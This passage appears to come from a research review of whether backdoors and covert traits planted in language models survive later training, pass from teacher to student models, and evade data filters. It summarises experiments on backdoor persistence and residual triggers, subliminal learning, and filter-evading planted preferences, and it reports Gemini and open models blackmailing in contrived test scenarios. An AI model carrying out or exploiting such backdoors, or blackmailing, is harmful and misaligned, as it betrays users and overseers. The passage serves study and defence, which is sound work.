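Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A backdoor meant to produce gibberish succeeds if the model's output breaks down in almost any way. Zhan and colleagues' agents had to issue one exact command with the right file and address. A slightly damaged backdoor could pass the first test and fail the second, so some of the gap between 100% and 7% may reflect the difficulty of the behaviour.

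Another factor is whether the later training teaches the opposite of the hidden behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used safety data that trained models to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor meant to undo those refusals failed, while the gibberish backdoor, which nothing in the data addressed, survived. This explanation fits both results well, but the team also suspected that its models were too weak to give a coherent answer to a harmful request in the first place, because they had only about 5% of the full pretraining of the model whose design they copied. *Sleeper Agents* is also evidence against a simple version of the explanation, because safety training there often failed to remove backdoors that it was meant to oppose.

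The topic of the later training has a less consistent effect. The agents that lost most of their backdoor had trained on new examples of the same kind of work in which the trigger appeared. The model that revealed its system prompt had moved from programming to news and kept about 40% of its backdoor. This suggests that a backdoor weakens faster when the later training resembles the work in which the trigger appeared. But the model of Cui and colleagues trained on the same task that contained its backdoor and kept 70%. The amount of training could explain this, since the studies also differ in number of steps, batch size and learning rate.

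The studies also planted their behaviours at different stages. Zhang's team spread its poisoned data throughout pretraining, while most of the others used a short burst of fine-tuning. A behaviour learned alongside everything else might be harder to remove than one added at the end. This remains a guess, because none of the studies in the table planted the same behaviour both ways and compared how much of it later training removed.

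The results on model size are also mixed. In *Sleeper Agents*, larger models kept their backdoors more often. Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating attack but saw no clear pattern for the other three attacks. In the main software-agent experiment, the middle-sized model retained its backdoor best. Those three models don't isolate the effect of size, though, because the 30-billion-weight model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any one token and comes from a newer generation than the other two.

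Why training that never mentions a trigger should weaken the response to it at all is a question for mathematical analysis.

### How far small runs speak for a laboratory's training

The largest model tested after further training in these experiments had 30 billion weights, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. The amounts of training differ even more. Zhan's team fine-tuned on 5,000 records, while DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in R1's main fine-tuning stage. The Olmo team ran reinforcement learning for 21 more days after its first release, while the software agents were trained for 150 small steps.

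Much of this suggests that small experiments overstate how well backdoors survive. The fresh-data result is the strongest evidence. If a few thousand new records could bring a backdoor from about 17% to 2%, hundreds of thousands of varied examples might remove an ordinary backdoor entirely. Laboratories also train on many kinds of task, so some of the data is more likely to resemble the trigger's context.

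Other differences, though, could help a backdoor last longer. Developers usually want to preserve what a model can already do, so they may lower the learning rate or mix in old data, which could also protect a backdoor. Larger models can learn from fewer examples. Poison in a pretraining dataset may also return if a developer reuses some of the old text when extending a base model's training. The experiments in the table all kept their later training data clean, but a developer that doesn't know about the poison can't ensure this.

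Whether a backdoor survives later training also depends on the insider's skill. Most of the figures describe ordinary backdoors, and the gap between 20% and 74% shows how much preparation can change the result. Even if a laboratory's training would erase a typical backdoor, it might not erase one that a skilled insider had carefully prepared.

A low success rate can also matter more than it seems. If a trigger works 7% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 30 times has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that ignores the trigger in one session will often ignore it in similar ones. Even so, a command that sends out credentials needs to work only once, whereas a hidden bias that appears in 7% of answers would have much less effect than one that appears in all of them.

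As *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* points out, the pretraining studies measured what chatbots write and did not test whether poisoned pretraining data can make a finished agent take a harmful action. Zhan's experiment did measure actions, but its backdoor was added after pretraining. An insider who corrupts pretraining data to control an agent would need the planted behaviour to last through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and to carry over from text to working commands.

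An AI developer could measure how well backdoors survive its own training more directly than any outside researcher can. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several doses, and test them at the end of training. The developer would know the triggers and could see which stage of training weakened each backdoor. The results would apply only to the kinds of backdoor it planted, and a careful attacker might choose another kind.

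## Mathematical analysis: why some alterations fade and others last

Many of the backdoors in those experiments weakened under clean training that didn't include their triggers. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. A model can lose behaviour it learned earlier when it is trained on new tasks, because the same weights contribute to many behaviours and ordinary training adjusts them to fit only the current data.

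### Why forgetting is uneven

Training on clean data does little to correct a model's response to an input that the data never contains. Each training step changes the weights to make the desired answers to a few examples more likely. If no example contains the trigger, none of them penalizes the hidden response. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of early research, notes that a backdoor is inactive while a model processes clean inputs, though fine-tuning may eventually make the model forget it.

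The survey describes a 2018 attempt to remove a backdoor by deleting the neurons (the network's basic units) that were least active on clean inputs, where an inactive backdoor might sit. Deletion alone could not remove the backdoor without significantly harming the model's normal performance, but deletion combined with fine-tuning worked. The backdoor therefore probably shared neurons with ordinary behaviour, which would also explain how clean training can damage a backdoor.

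A model can forget some behaviour because the new training data leaves it out. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different groups of weights in turn and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new data. A token's output embedding is the set of weights that determines how readily the model produces that token. The forgetting probably happens because each training step makes the correct next token more likely and all others less likely, so training only ever makes an absent token less likely.

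Han and colleagues studied ordinary forgetting, but their result may also matter for backdoors. A backdoor that makes a model switch to German could weaken during English-only training because German words become less likely in every context. A backdoor that issues a common computer command would weaken less in this way.

### What one training step does to a backdoor

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the desired answers a low probability. Zhan and colleagues define a backdoor's loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the hidden response to a triggered input, averaged over many such inputs. A probability of about 90% corresponds to a loss of 0.10. The gradient of a loss has one number for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases.

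Let θ stand for the weights, G_cl for the gradient of the loss on clean data, and η for the learning rate. One step of clean training moves the weights against the clean gradient:

θ′ = θ − η G_cl

For a small change in the weights, the backdoor's loss L_bd changes by about the dot product of its own gradient, G_bd, and that change. (To get a dot product, multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the results.) Putting in the clean step gives

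L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η (G_bd · G_cl)

If the dot product is negative, the backdoor's loss rises and the backdoor erodes. If it is zero, the step doesn't change the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor, even though the developer doesn't intend it.

Suppose a model had only two weights, with a backdoor gradient of (2, 0) and a clean gradient of (−0.25, 3). The dot product is 2 × (−0.25) + 0 × 3 = −0.5. Most of the clean step changes the second weight, which doesn't affect the backdoor, but a small part moves the first weight in the direction that weakens the backdoor.

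With a learning rate of 0.01, this step raises the backdoor's loss by 0.005. If the product stays at −0.5 for 100 steps, the loss rises from 0.10 to 0.60, and the probability of the hidden response falls from about 90% to 55%.

By the same arithmetic, a long, exact response like the software agents' command is especially fragile. For a 20-token command, the average probability per token only has to drop from 99.5% to 97% to produce the same fall.

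The argument applies to any previously learned behaviour. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) states that forgetting occurs when the product is negative on average over training, and that this first-order effect vanishes when two tasks rely on separate mechanisms in the model. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports that language models are most at risk of forgetting examples whose gradients conflict strongly with the new training.

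The formula also helps explain some earlier results. When a model has already learned its clean data, the clean gradient is small and has little effect on the backdoor. This fits the results for the software agents, whose backdoor barely weakened with more training on the same records but almost disappeared with training on new ones. It may also explain some of the failures in *Sleeper Agents*, since a model that already answers ordinary safety prompts well has little to learn from them.

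The light reinforcement learning in the software-agent experiment is another example. It used fewer steps and a much lower learning rate than the fine-tuning, so if the gradients were the same size, its total effect on the backdoor would have been about 2,000 times smaller. The comparison is rough, and Zhan's team does not claim that its analysis predicts the effects of reinforcement learning.

### Where the approximation breaks down

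The formula describes one small step from one set of weights. Each step changes both gradients slightly, so their product may change sign over thousands of steps. The success rate of the backdoor in the software agents rose and fell during fine-tuning rather than declining steadily.

The sign rule also fails in at least one measured case. Cui and colleagues compared the gradients of a standard backdoor with those of clean examples of the same task, and found a similarity of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. The rule predicts that a backdoor with positive similarity will grow stronger, but this one's success rate fell from 100% to 70%. A second backdoor, with a similarity of 0.60, stayed at 100%. The backdoor with higher similarity did survive better, but the dividing line between fading and lasting was not at zero.

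One possible reason is that the team measured similarity only at the output of the model's last layer, and the similarity could be different for the gradients of all the weights. Another possible reason is curvature, which the first-order formula ignores. When a model has learned a backdoor well, the backdoor's loss is close to its minimum and its gradient is close to zero, so the dot product is tiny. Moving the weights far in almost any direction will then tend to raise the loss. The upper limit that Cui's team derives for the backdoor's loss after fine-tuning includes a penalty that grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved. A similarity of 0.20 may have been too low to offset that penalty.

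Some older evidence suggests that curvature matters more for altered models. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found that models with backdoors settle in sharper minima than clean ones, so their loss rises more steeply as the weights move away. If this also holds for today's large models, clean training could erode a backdoor even when the two gradients don't conflict.

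Training software also rarely takes the plain step in the formula. Common methods scale each weight's step according to its recent gradients, so a weight with a small but steady gradient can move much further than it would under the formula. A more exact calculation would use the actual change in the weights in place of −η G_cl.

### Starting strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues used the formula to identify two properties, strength and gradient compatibility, that might explain why some backdoors last. A backdoor's strength is high when its loss is low before clean training begins. Gradient compatibility is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor's gradient, so it has the same sign as their dot product.

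To test strength, the researchers compared variants of one altered model that had different strengths but compatibility close to zero. After the same clean fine-tuning, the weakest variants gave the hidden response 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%. In two further comparisons they held strength nearly fixed, and the hidden response generally became more frequent as compatibility rose, although not at every point. Changing either property slightly changed the other, so the experiments don't show exactly how much each one contributes.

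Their measurements of the three ordinary backdoors suggest why the middle-sized model kept its backdoor best:

| Model size (weights) | Strength | Gradient compatibility | Success after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

The middle model's backdoor was the strongest and conflicted least with clean training. Three models are too few to separate these two explanations, and gradients are only roughly comparable across models.

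The one-step formula doesn't explain on its own why strength should matter so much. A strength of 10.9 corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002, and the loss has to reach 1.6 before the probability of the hidden response falls to 20%. If every step added the same amount to the loss, a stronger alteration would take almost the same number of steps to reach 1.6.

A simple model of a single choice gives a better explanation. Let m be the margin by which the AI model favours the hidden response over the normal one, so that the probability of the hidden response is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). For a well-learned backdoor, the strength that Zhan's team measured is almost equal to m. Suppose clean training lowers m by 0.01 at each step. A backdoor that starts at m = 10 works 99.3% of the time after 500 steps, 50% after 1,000 and 0.7% after 1,500. One that starts at m = 15 still works 99.3% of the time after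 1,000 steps.

In this model, a backdoor can lose half of its margin before tests detect any change, and two backdoors that both work every time can differ greatly in how close they are to failing. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they took the five backdoors that had best survived a further round of training in one group of tasks and planted them again using examples written by a different model. Both versions worked every time at first. The same further training then erased four of the five new versions, whereas the originals had kept success rates of 54% to 77%. Some of this drop could be chance, because the team had picked the strongest survivors.

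Neither property is much use to a developer looking for an unknown backdoor, because calculating either one requires examples of the trigger and the hidden response.

### Does a model drift back towards its pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the broad behaviour they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. They compare a model's datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a soft spring further than a stiff one, and a small amount of new data similarly disturbs what the model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one.

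The theorem treats a model as a program that compresses its training data. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, adding a little new data worsens the model's fit to the fine-tuning data roughly 1,000 times as fast as it worsens the fit to the pretraining data. The theorem assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution and that the model compresses all the datasets together. It considers only the datasets' sizes, so it doesn't directly cover the order of training.

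In one of their experiments, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model at successive points in fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier ones' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, although some of the differences were tiny.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the safe or positive text scored better at first, but their scores fell faster during the second stage. The early fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

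These experiments used models released before 2025, the largest with 13 billion weights. The team did not follow the effect through a full cycle of pretraining and alignment because of the cost. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) linked the drift to examples with large gradients, where the answer in the new data is far from the aligned model's own answer.

If elasticity holds, a disposition that an insider adds late, through a small fine-tuning set, should tend to fade as training continues. One planted widely in the pretraining data should last longer, because it is part of the behaviour the model drifts back to. Elasticity would also be a problem for defenders, since safety training that suppresses an early alteration is itself a small, late change. Further fine-tuning on unrelated data might then weaken the safety training and bring the alteration back.

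For backdoors, the number of planted examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples with planted ones mixed in. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean data increased a hundredfold. Unlike safe and unsafe answers to the same question, clean examples and a backdoor do not compete for the same inputs.

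A newer paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, describes agents that researchers pretrained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The researchers counted a triggered prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command. In the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, the success rates after the three stages were 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% when the trigger was ordinary text. When the trigger was a rare string, they were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

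Preference training and reinforcement learning thus removed almost nothing. The effect of supervised fine-tuning is harder to judge, because the base model rarely gave the command before it had learned the chat format. The rates are also inflated relative to those from the software-agent experiment, which allowed one attempt per input rather than 32. A model that succeeds on about 8% of single attempts would succeed at least once in 32 independent attempts 92% of the time. The study supports the idea that early poison can last, but it doesn't show that it lasts better than late poison.

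### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train directly against it. Huang's team planted a second, known backdoor and then trained it away, a step they call decontamination, hoping the original would disappear too.

The second backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of the 115 experiments, so the 56% erasure rate refers to the other 100. The outcomes before decontamination were:

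| Effect of planting the second backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Original backdoor erased | 56 |
| Original trigger still recognised, but original action gone | 19 |
| Original backdoor partly working | 10 |
| Original backdoor still working | 15 |
| Second backdoor failed to take hold | 15 |

The team could score recognition separately because it had trained each agent to write a fixed phrase whenever it noticed a trigger. In 8 of the 19 cases in the second row, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time. This happened more often when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two locations, and in those pairs the original backdoor never survived intact. A likely explanation is that the model had learned one general response to that type of trigger, and the new training replaced the action attached to it.

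Decontamination brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the team trained the agent to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when they trained it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action. These 40 runs over-represent cases in which the original backdoor had not fully survived the second backdoor, so the method looks somewhat better than it is. All the experiments used the same model and test environment.

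The method may work because both backdoors teach the agent to drop the user's request when it sees a particular cue. Gradients from training against one could therefore strongly counteract the other, while gradients from ordinary clean data would not. There is little direct evidence for this. Of the 10,000 weights that each backdoor changed most, an average of 1.76% were the same for both in three cases where the original backdoor was erased, and 1.03% in two cases where it survived. The team describes these figures as preliminary.

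Backdoors were harder to remove when one model had several. When the team planted two to four at once and then added another, an original was erased in only 28 of 78 checks. Decontaminating one known backdoor still brought the others below 5% in 52 of 60 cases, but a French-language backdoor still worked every time after the team removed one triggered by network addresses.

### Why normal behaviour does not prove removal

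An agent has to recognize a trigger before it can act on it, and training can stop the action without affecting the recognition. After refusal training, all three models checked still wrote the recognition phrase every time the second trigger appeared, although they no longer carried out the action. An evaluator who counted only harmful actions would have concluded that the training had fully worked.

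The team found traces of the old trigger in one decontaminated agent by estimating which words the model's internal state made more likely at each layer. Before the cleanup, words related to the trigger dominated the later layers on triggered inputs. Afterwards, words from the normal answer dominated the final layers, but a few words related to the trigger remained among the ten most favoured in the middle layers.

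These traces show that the cleanup had not returned the agent to its state before the tampering. They do not clearly prove that the agent still recognised its trigger, because before the cleanup, trigger-related words were also prominent on inputs without the trigger, until the last layer. The traces may be a general residue of the poisoned training.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warned that a backdoor's internal features can remain after cleanup even when the attack success rate is very low, and that an attacker could use this residue to reactivate the backdoor. In the single-choice model described earlier, a margin of −5 gives the hidden response a probability of 0.7%, and a margin of −15 gives it less than one in a million. A backdoor at either margin could easily score zero in 100 tests, but the one at −5 would need much less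 retraining to work again.

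## Experiments on new models: do general dispositions pass from teacher to student, and can filtering stop them?

A developer who doubts that further training has removed a covert change from a model can discard its weights and pretrain a new one, but the new model may still inherit preferences and habits if it learns from text the old one wrote. An obvious precaution is to filter out examples that show the unwanted trait. Since 2025, researchers have tested how readily traits pass from one model to another and how much filtering helps.

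### The owl experiment

The owl experiment by Vo and colleagues followed an earlier one in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Cloud, Le and colleagues used a system prompt, not fine-tuning, to make the teacher like owls, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the teacher's filtered number sequences. The copy never saw the prompt, but it became much more likely to choose owls when asked about animals. The team called this subliminal learning, meaning that a student acquires a teacher's trait from outputs unrelated to that trait.

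*Nature* published the study in April 2026. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite mentioned the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so the first student would have given some of those answers anyway. Vo and colleagues later found a similar rate in their open model.

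Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student. Cloud's team had a misaligned teacher, one inclined to give harmful answers, write number sequences, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest still became misaligned. The team also had a misaligned teacher write out its reasoning on maths problems, and kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless. Students trained on it became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

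The team also tried to find the traits in the data by asking language models to classify the examples, putting examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and reading many examples by hand. None of these methods worked reliably.

In these experiments, a teacher passed its preference to a student only if both models started from the same weights, which can be those of a finished assistant or a pretrained base model. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed its preference to a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not to one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are different models but passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

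### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and a student begin with the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, moves the student towards the teacher.

A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose that acquiring the trait shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. For a given question, let J be a table of how fast each part of the model's answer changes as each weight changes. The teacher's answer then differs from the student's by about Jδ. If training reduces half the squared difference between the two answers, one step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

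Δ = η Jᵀ(Jδ)

where Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product of this change with the teacher's shift is

δ · Δ = η |Jδ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher.

In a toy model with two weights, the first mostly affects which animals the model favours and the second which numbers it chooses. The owl trait has shifted the teacher's weights by 0.3 and 0.1. The answer to a question about numbers changes by 0.1 per unit of the first weight and 0.5 per unit of the second, so the teacher's answer differs from the student's by 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08. Training the student on that answer with a learning rate of 1 moves its weights by 0.008 and 0.04. The first weight has moved slightly towards owls, although the question was about numbers.

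In a student with different starting weights, the weight in the same position may do something unrelated, so there is no guarantee that the student moves towards a preference for owls. The theorem is also about distance between weights, so a student could move closer to its teacher without ever mentioning an owl. When the trait comes from a prompt, as it did in the main experiment, the teacher's weights have not changed, so the simplified argument does not strictly apply.

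### An artefact of the training method?

Most experiments with open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights W₀, the result is

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

where B and A are two narrow tables, α sets the size of the addition, and r, the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can take. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

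*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer rose with LoRA rank and then fell, and that it disappeared under full fine-tuning. In tests on a Qwen model, a liking for cats passed best at rank 8 and a liking for owls at rank 64, while a liking for dolphins did not pass at all. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. Cloud's team got its most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service changes the weights, so those results don't settle whether the effect depends on LoRA.

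In a November 2026 reply, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute the rise and fall, pointing out that each rank needs its own learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. They reported each rank at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so a typical run might show less.

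Like LoRA, penalties that kept the student close to its starting weights increased transfer, and so did adding more distinct examples. Feng and colleagues suggest that all three favour simpler solutions, and that a general preference for cats may be a simpler way to fit the teacher's numbers than many separate adjustments. If they are right, a developer who restricts how far a new model's weights can change in order to keep out unwanted traits may let more of them in. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than rank-2 LoRA to transfer the preference, but large developers have that much.

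Another part of the criticism still holds. Nief and colleagues found that the trait often appeared only when the test used the same system prompt as the training. One student, fine-tuned under Qwen's default system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt but in 12.9% with no system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. A developer who checks a new model under only one prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

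### A single direction inside the model

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which, unlike its weights, change with every input. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's behaviour in a certain direction when added to the activations.

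Researchers found that a prompt telling a model to love an animal has roughly the same effect as one steering vector. When a student was trained on numbers the prompted teacher wrote, its activations gradually shifted in nearly the same direction. Undoing that shift after training removed more than half of the student's preference for the animal. When the researchers blocked the vector in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

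This would explain why some preferences pass and others don't. Of the 16 animals tested on Qwen2.5, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had vectors that did not change the model's stated preference, and none of these four preferences passed to a student. It would also explain the weak transfer between unrelated models, since different models represent the same concept with different directions.

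This account complicates estimates about secret loyalties. Blank and colleagues found that student models did not subliminally learn prompts whose effect a single vector can't approximate. Loving an animal influences a model in a simple, constant way, but one vector may not capture a loyalty that requires the model to judge when to act, and for whom. On this account, such a loyalty would pass less easily, though nobody has tested that.

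### How closely the two models must match

Blank's team found subliminal learning only under low-rank training and only with optimizers that scale each weight's step. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found it under full fine-tuning with unscaled steps, though in a much smaller model with 160 million weights (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*).

They also used families of small public models whose makers had varied one ingredient at a time. For each teacher-student pair, they measured how much more probable the teacher's favourite animal became in the student than in control students taught by an unbiased teacher. The table gives the number of students that beat every control, and the median rise among those students only.

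| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the pretraining text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither starting weights nor order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

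So shared starting weights help a great deal but aren't necessary. Transfer between unrelated models was typically tiny, though the largest rise among students that shared neither starting weights nor order was 61.1 points. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings to see whether transfer could happen at all, so the table doesn't show how often it would happen in practice.

They also tested on-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek used to combine its specialists into V4. It passed on preferences more consistently and with less training than number sequences did. They then removed the names of ten animals from the probabilities that the student learned from. When the teacher and student were the same model, transfer fell sharply but did not stop. Much of the trait had passed through the probabilities of animal names, even in text that didn't mention animals.

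The strength of a teacher's bias also didn't reliably predict how much of it the student would pick up. Two teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass on very different amounts, depending on how the team had trained the preference into them.

### Measuring the wrong trait

A student doesn't always acquire exactly the trait its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, told teachers to prefer one colour, city or animal out of 30, then measured how the student's probability of naming each one changed. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. They measured proportional gains in probability, which favours answers that were unlikely to begin with, but they report the same pattern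 in final probabilities. All of their teachers and students started from the same checkpoint.

The form of the question can also affect whether a trait shows up. In tests by Feng and colleagues, some student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal when asked to tell a story. Feng and colleagues recommend using both kinds of question. A developer that suspects its old model of favouring one company should test the new model on that company's partners and rivals too, using both ordinary tasks and direct questions.

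### Traits that passed from one Gemini model to another

The number-sequence experiments used unusual training data and a harmless trait, a favourite animal. The Google DeepMind team that reused Olmo's prompts worked with real data, a commercial model and traits that the company wanted to remove. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team did not claim this for other developers' models. Although fine-tuning data helps shape these properties, removing bad examples from it works surprisingly poorly. The sequel, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, examines why.

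The team studied three traits, which it called hereditary:

- **Date confusion**, in which Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026. The team asked for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often the model expressed doubt.
- **Blackmail**, which it measured in an invented workplace scenario that it calls highly contrived.
- **Negative emotion**, which it scored from 0 to 10 after repeatedly telling the model that it was wrong.

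It then trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash several times on its 10,000 Olmo prompts, changing only the answers. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, models from two other developers, had written the set of answers that came with the Olmo data. The team generated the other sets with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

Date confusion and blackmail appeared in the model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not in those trained on the other answers. Every run used the same prompts and starting weights, so the answers must have caused the difference. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual fine-tuning data to the Olmo prompts, and the choice of teacher then made little difference.

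Students were confused about dates less often than their teachers but blackmailed more often. When the team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, while blackmail needed a smaller share to appear and varied more from run to run.

### Dropping examples and replacing answers

To find out which examples mattered, the team dropped or swapped answers on only the 734 prompts where either set of answers mentioned a date, and measured date confusion. It did the same on the 540 prompts where either set involved roleplay, and measured blackmail.

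| Answers on the selected prompts | Answers on all other prompts | Did the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Yes, almost as before |
| None (prompts dropped) | Olmo's | No, almost as before |

A set of prompts making up 5% to 7% of the data was thus enough to produce the trait, and changing the answers to those prompts was enough to remove it, yet deleting the prompts had almost no effect. After deletion, the student still seems to pick up the trait from milder signs of it in the remaining answers, or from the general character of the assistant that wrote them. When the answers are changed instead, the student has examples of how to behave in the situations where the trait would show.

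The team thinks Gemini blackmails in the test because it tends to role-play, so a student that picks up this tendency also picks up the blackmail. The researchers think date confusion comes most strongly from prompts about dates but is consistent enough with Gemini's other answers to reappear without those prompts. They aren't sure of either explanation. Passing on blackmail also seems to take very little data, since using Gemini's answers to only the 89 refused prompts from WildGuardMix increased it.

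Google DeepMind counts the results as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had different starting weights. Tang's team later found some transfer between models without shared starting weights, which weakens that argument a little. But that transfer was mostly small, and the Gemini traits depended on prompts plainly related to them, such as those about dates. Ordinary learning from the meaning of the answers looks like the better explanation.

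The comparison has one weakness. The team acknowledges that Olmo probably blackmailed no one because it wasn't capable enough to notice the chance. The Gemini model trained on Olmo's answers also noticed the chance slightly less often than the others. But even when it noticed, it blackmailed least often, so reduced ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### The same test with open models

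An independent researcher repeated the tests with open models, pairing teachers and students from different developers to make subliminal learning unlikely. After learning from Google's Gemma 4, which blackmailed in nearly every test, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed in 26% of tests, up from about 5%. Deleting the 844 prompts related to roleplay, out of 20,000, left the rate at 26%. Replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from a better-behaved model cut it to 8.7%. A smaller Qwen student learned almost no blackmail from the same teacher.

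Negative emotion did pass between open models, unlike in the Gemini result. A Qwen student trained on Gemma 3's answers showed some of Gemma's distress when told it was wrong, even after a filter had removed every answer that expressed distress. A stricter filter removed about twice as many examples but lowered the mean score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10.

Filtering failed most clearly with political censorship. A Llama student trained on a Qwen model's answers actively denied about 35% of documented facts on topics sensitive to the Chinese government, compared with about 1% for the untrained Llama. The filter for such topics had removed only 4 of 20,000 examples, so the behavior had come from answers about other things. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers lowered the rate to about 5%.

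In both the Gemini and the open experiments, supplying good answers worked better than removing bad ones, though the researchers knew which trait to correct.

### When someone plants the trait on purpose

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters against preferences planted deliberately in text that looked ordinary, whereas nobody designed the Gemini traits to evade a filter. The planted preferences included a liking for Ronald Reagan and one for the United Kingdom. None of the 11 defences they tried, which inspect or rewrite a dataset before training, consistently stopped the preference from reaching the student, and it often passed between models from different developers.

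Some of these defences assumed far more knowledge than a real developer would have. In one, the team told a language model exactly how the attack worked and which target it favoured, then used the model as a filter. The model flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. In another, a different model rewrote every answer. The table shows the percentage of questions about favourites that GPT-4.1 mini answered with the planted target after training. For the control column, the team removed 10% of the examples at random.

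| Target | Control | After the informed filter | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Rewriting more than halved the rate for three targets but raised it for the fourth. The team also trained a classifier on examples of the poison itself. Filtering with it eliminated the preference for Stalin and left the rates for the other three targets between 34% and 56%.

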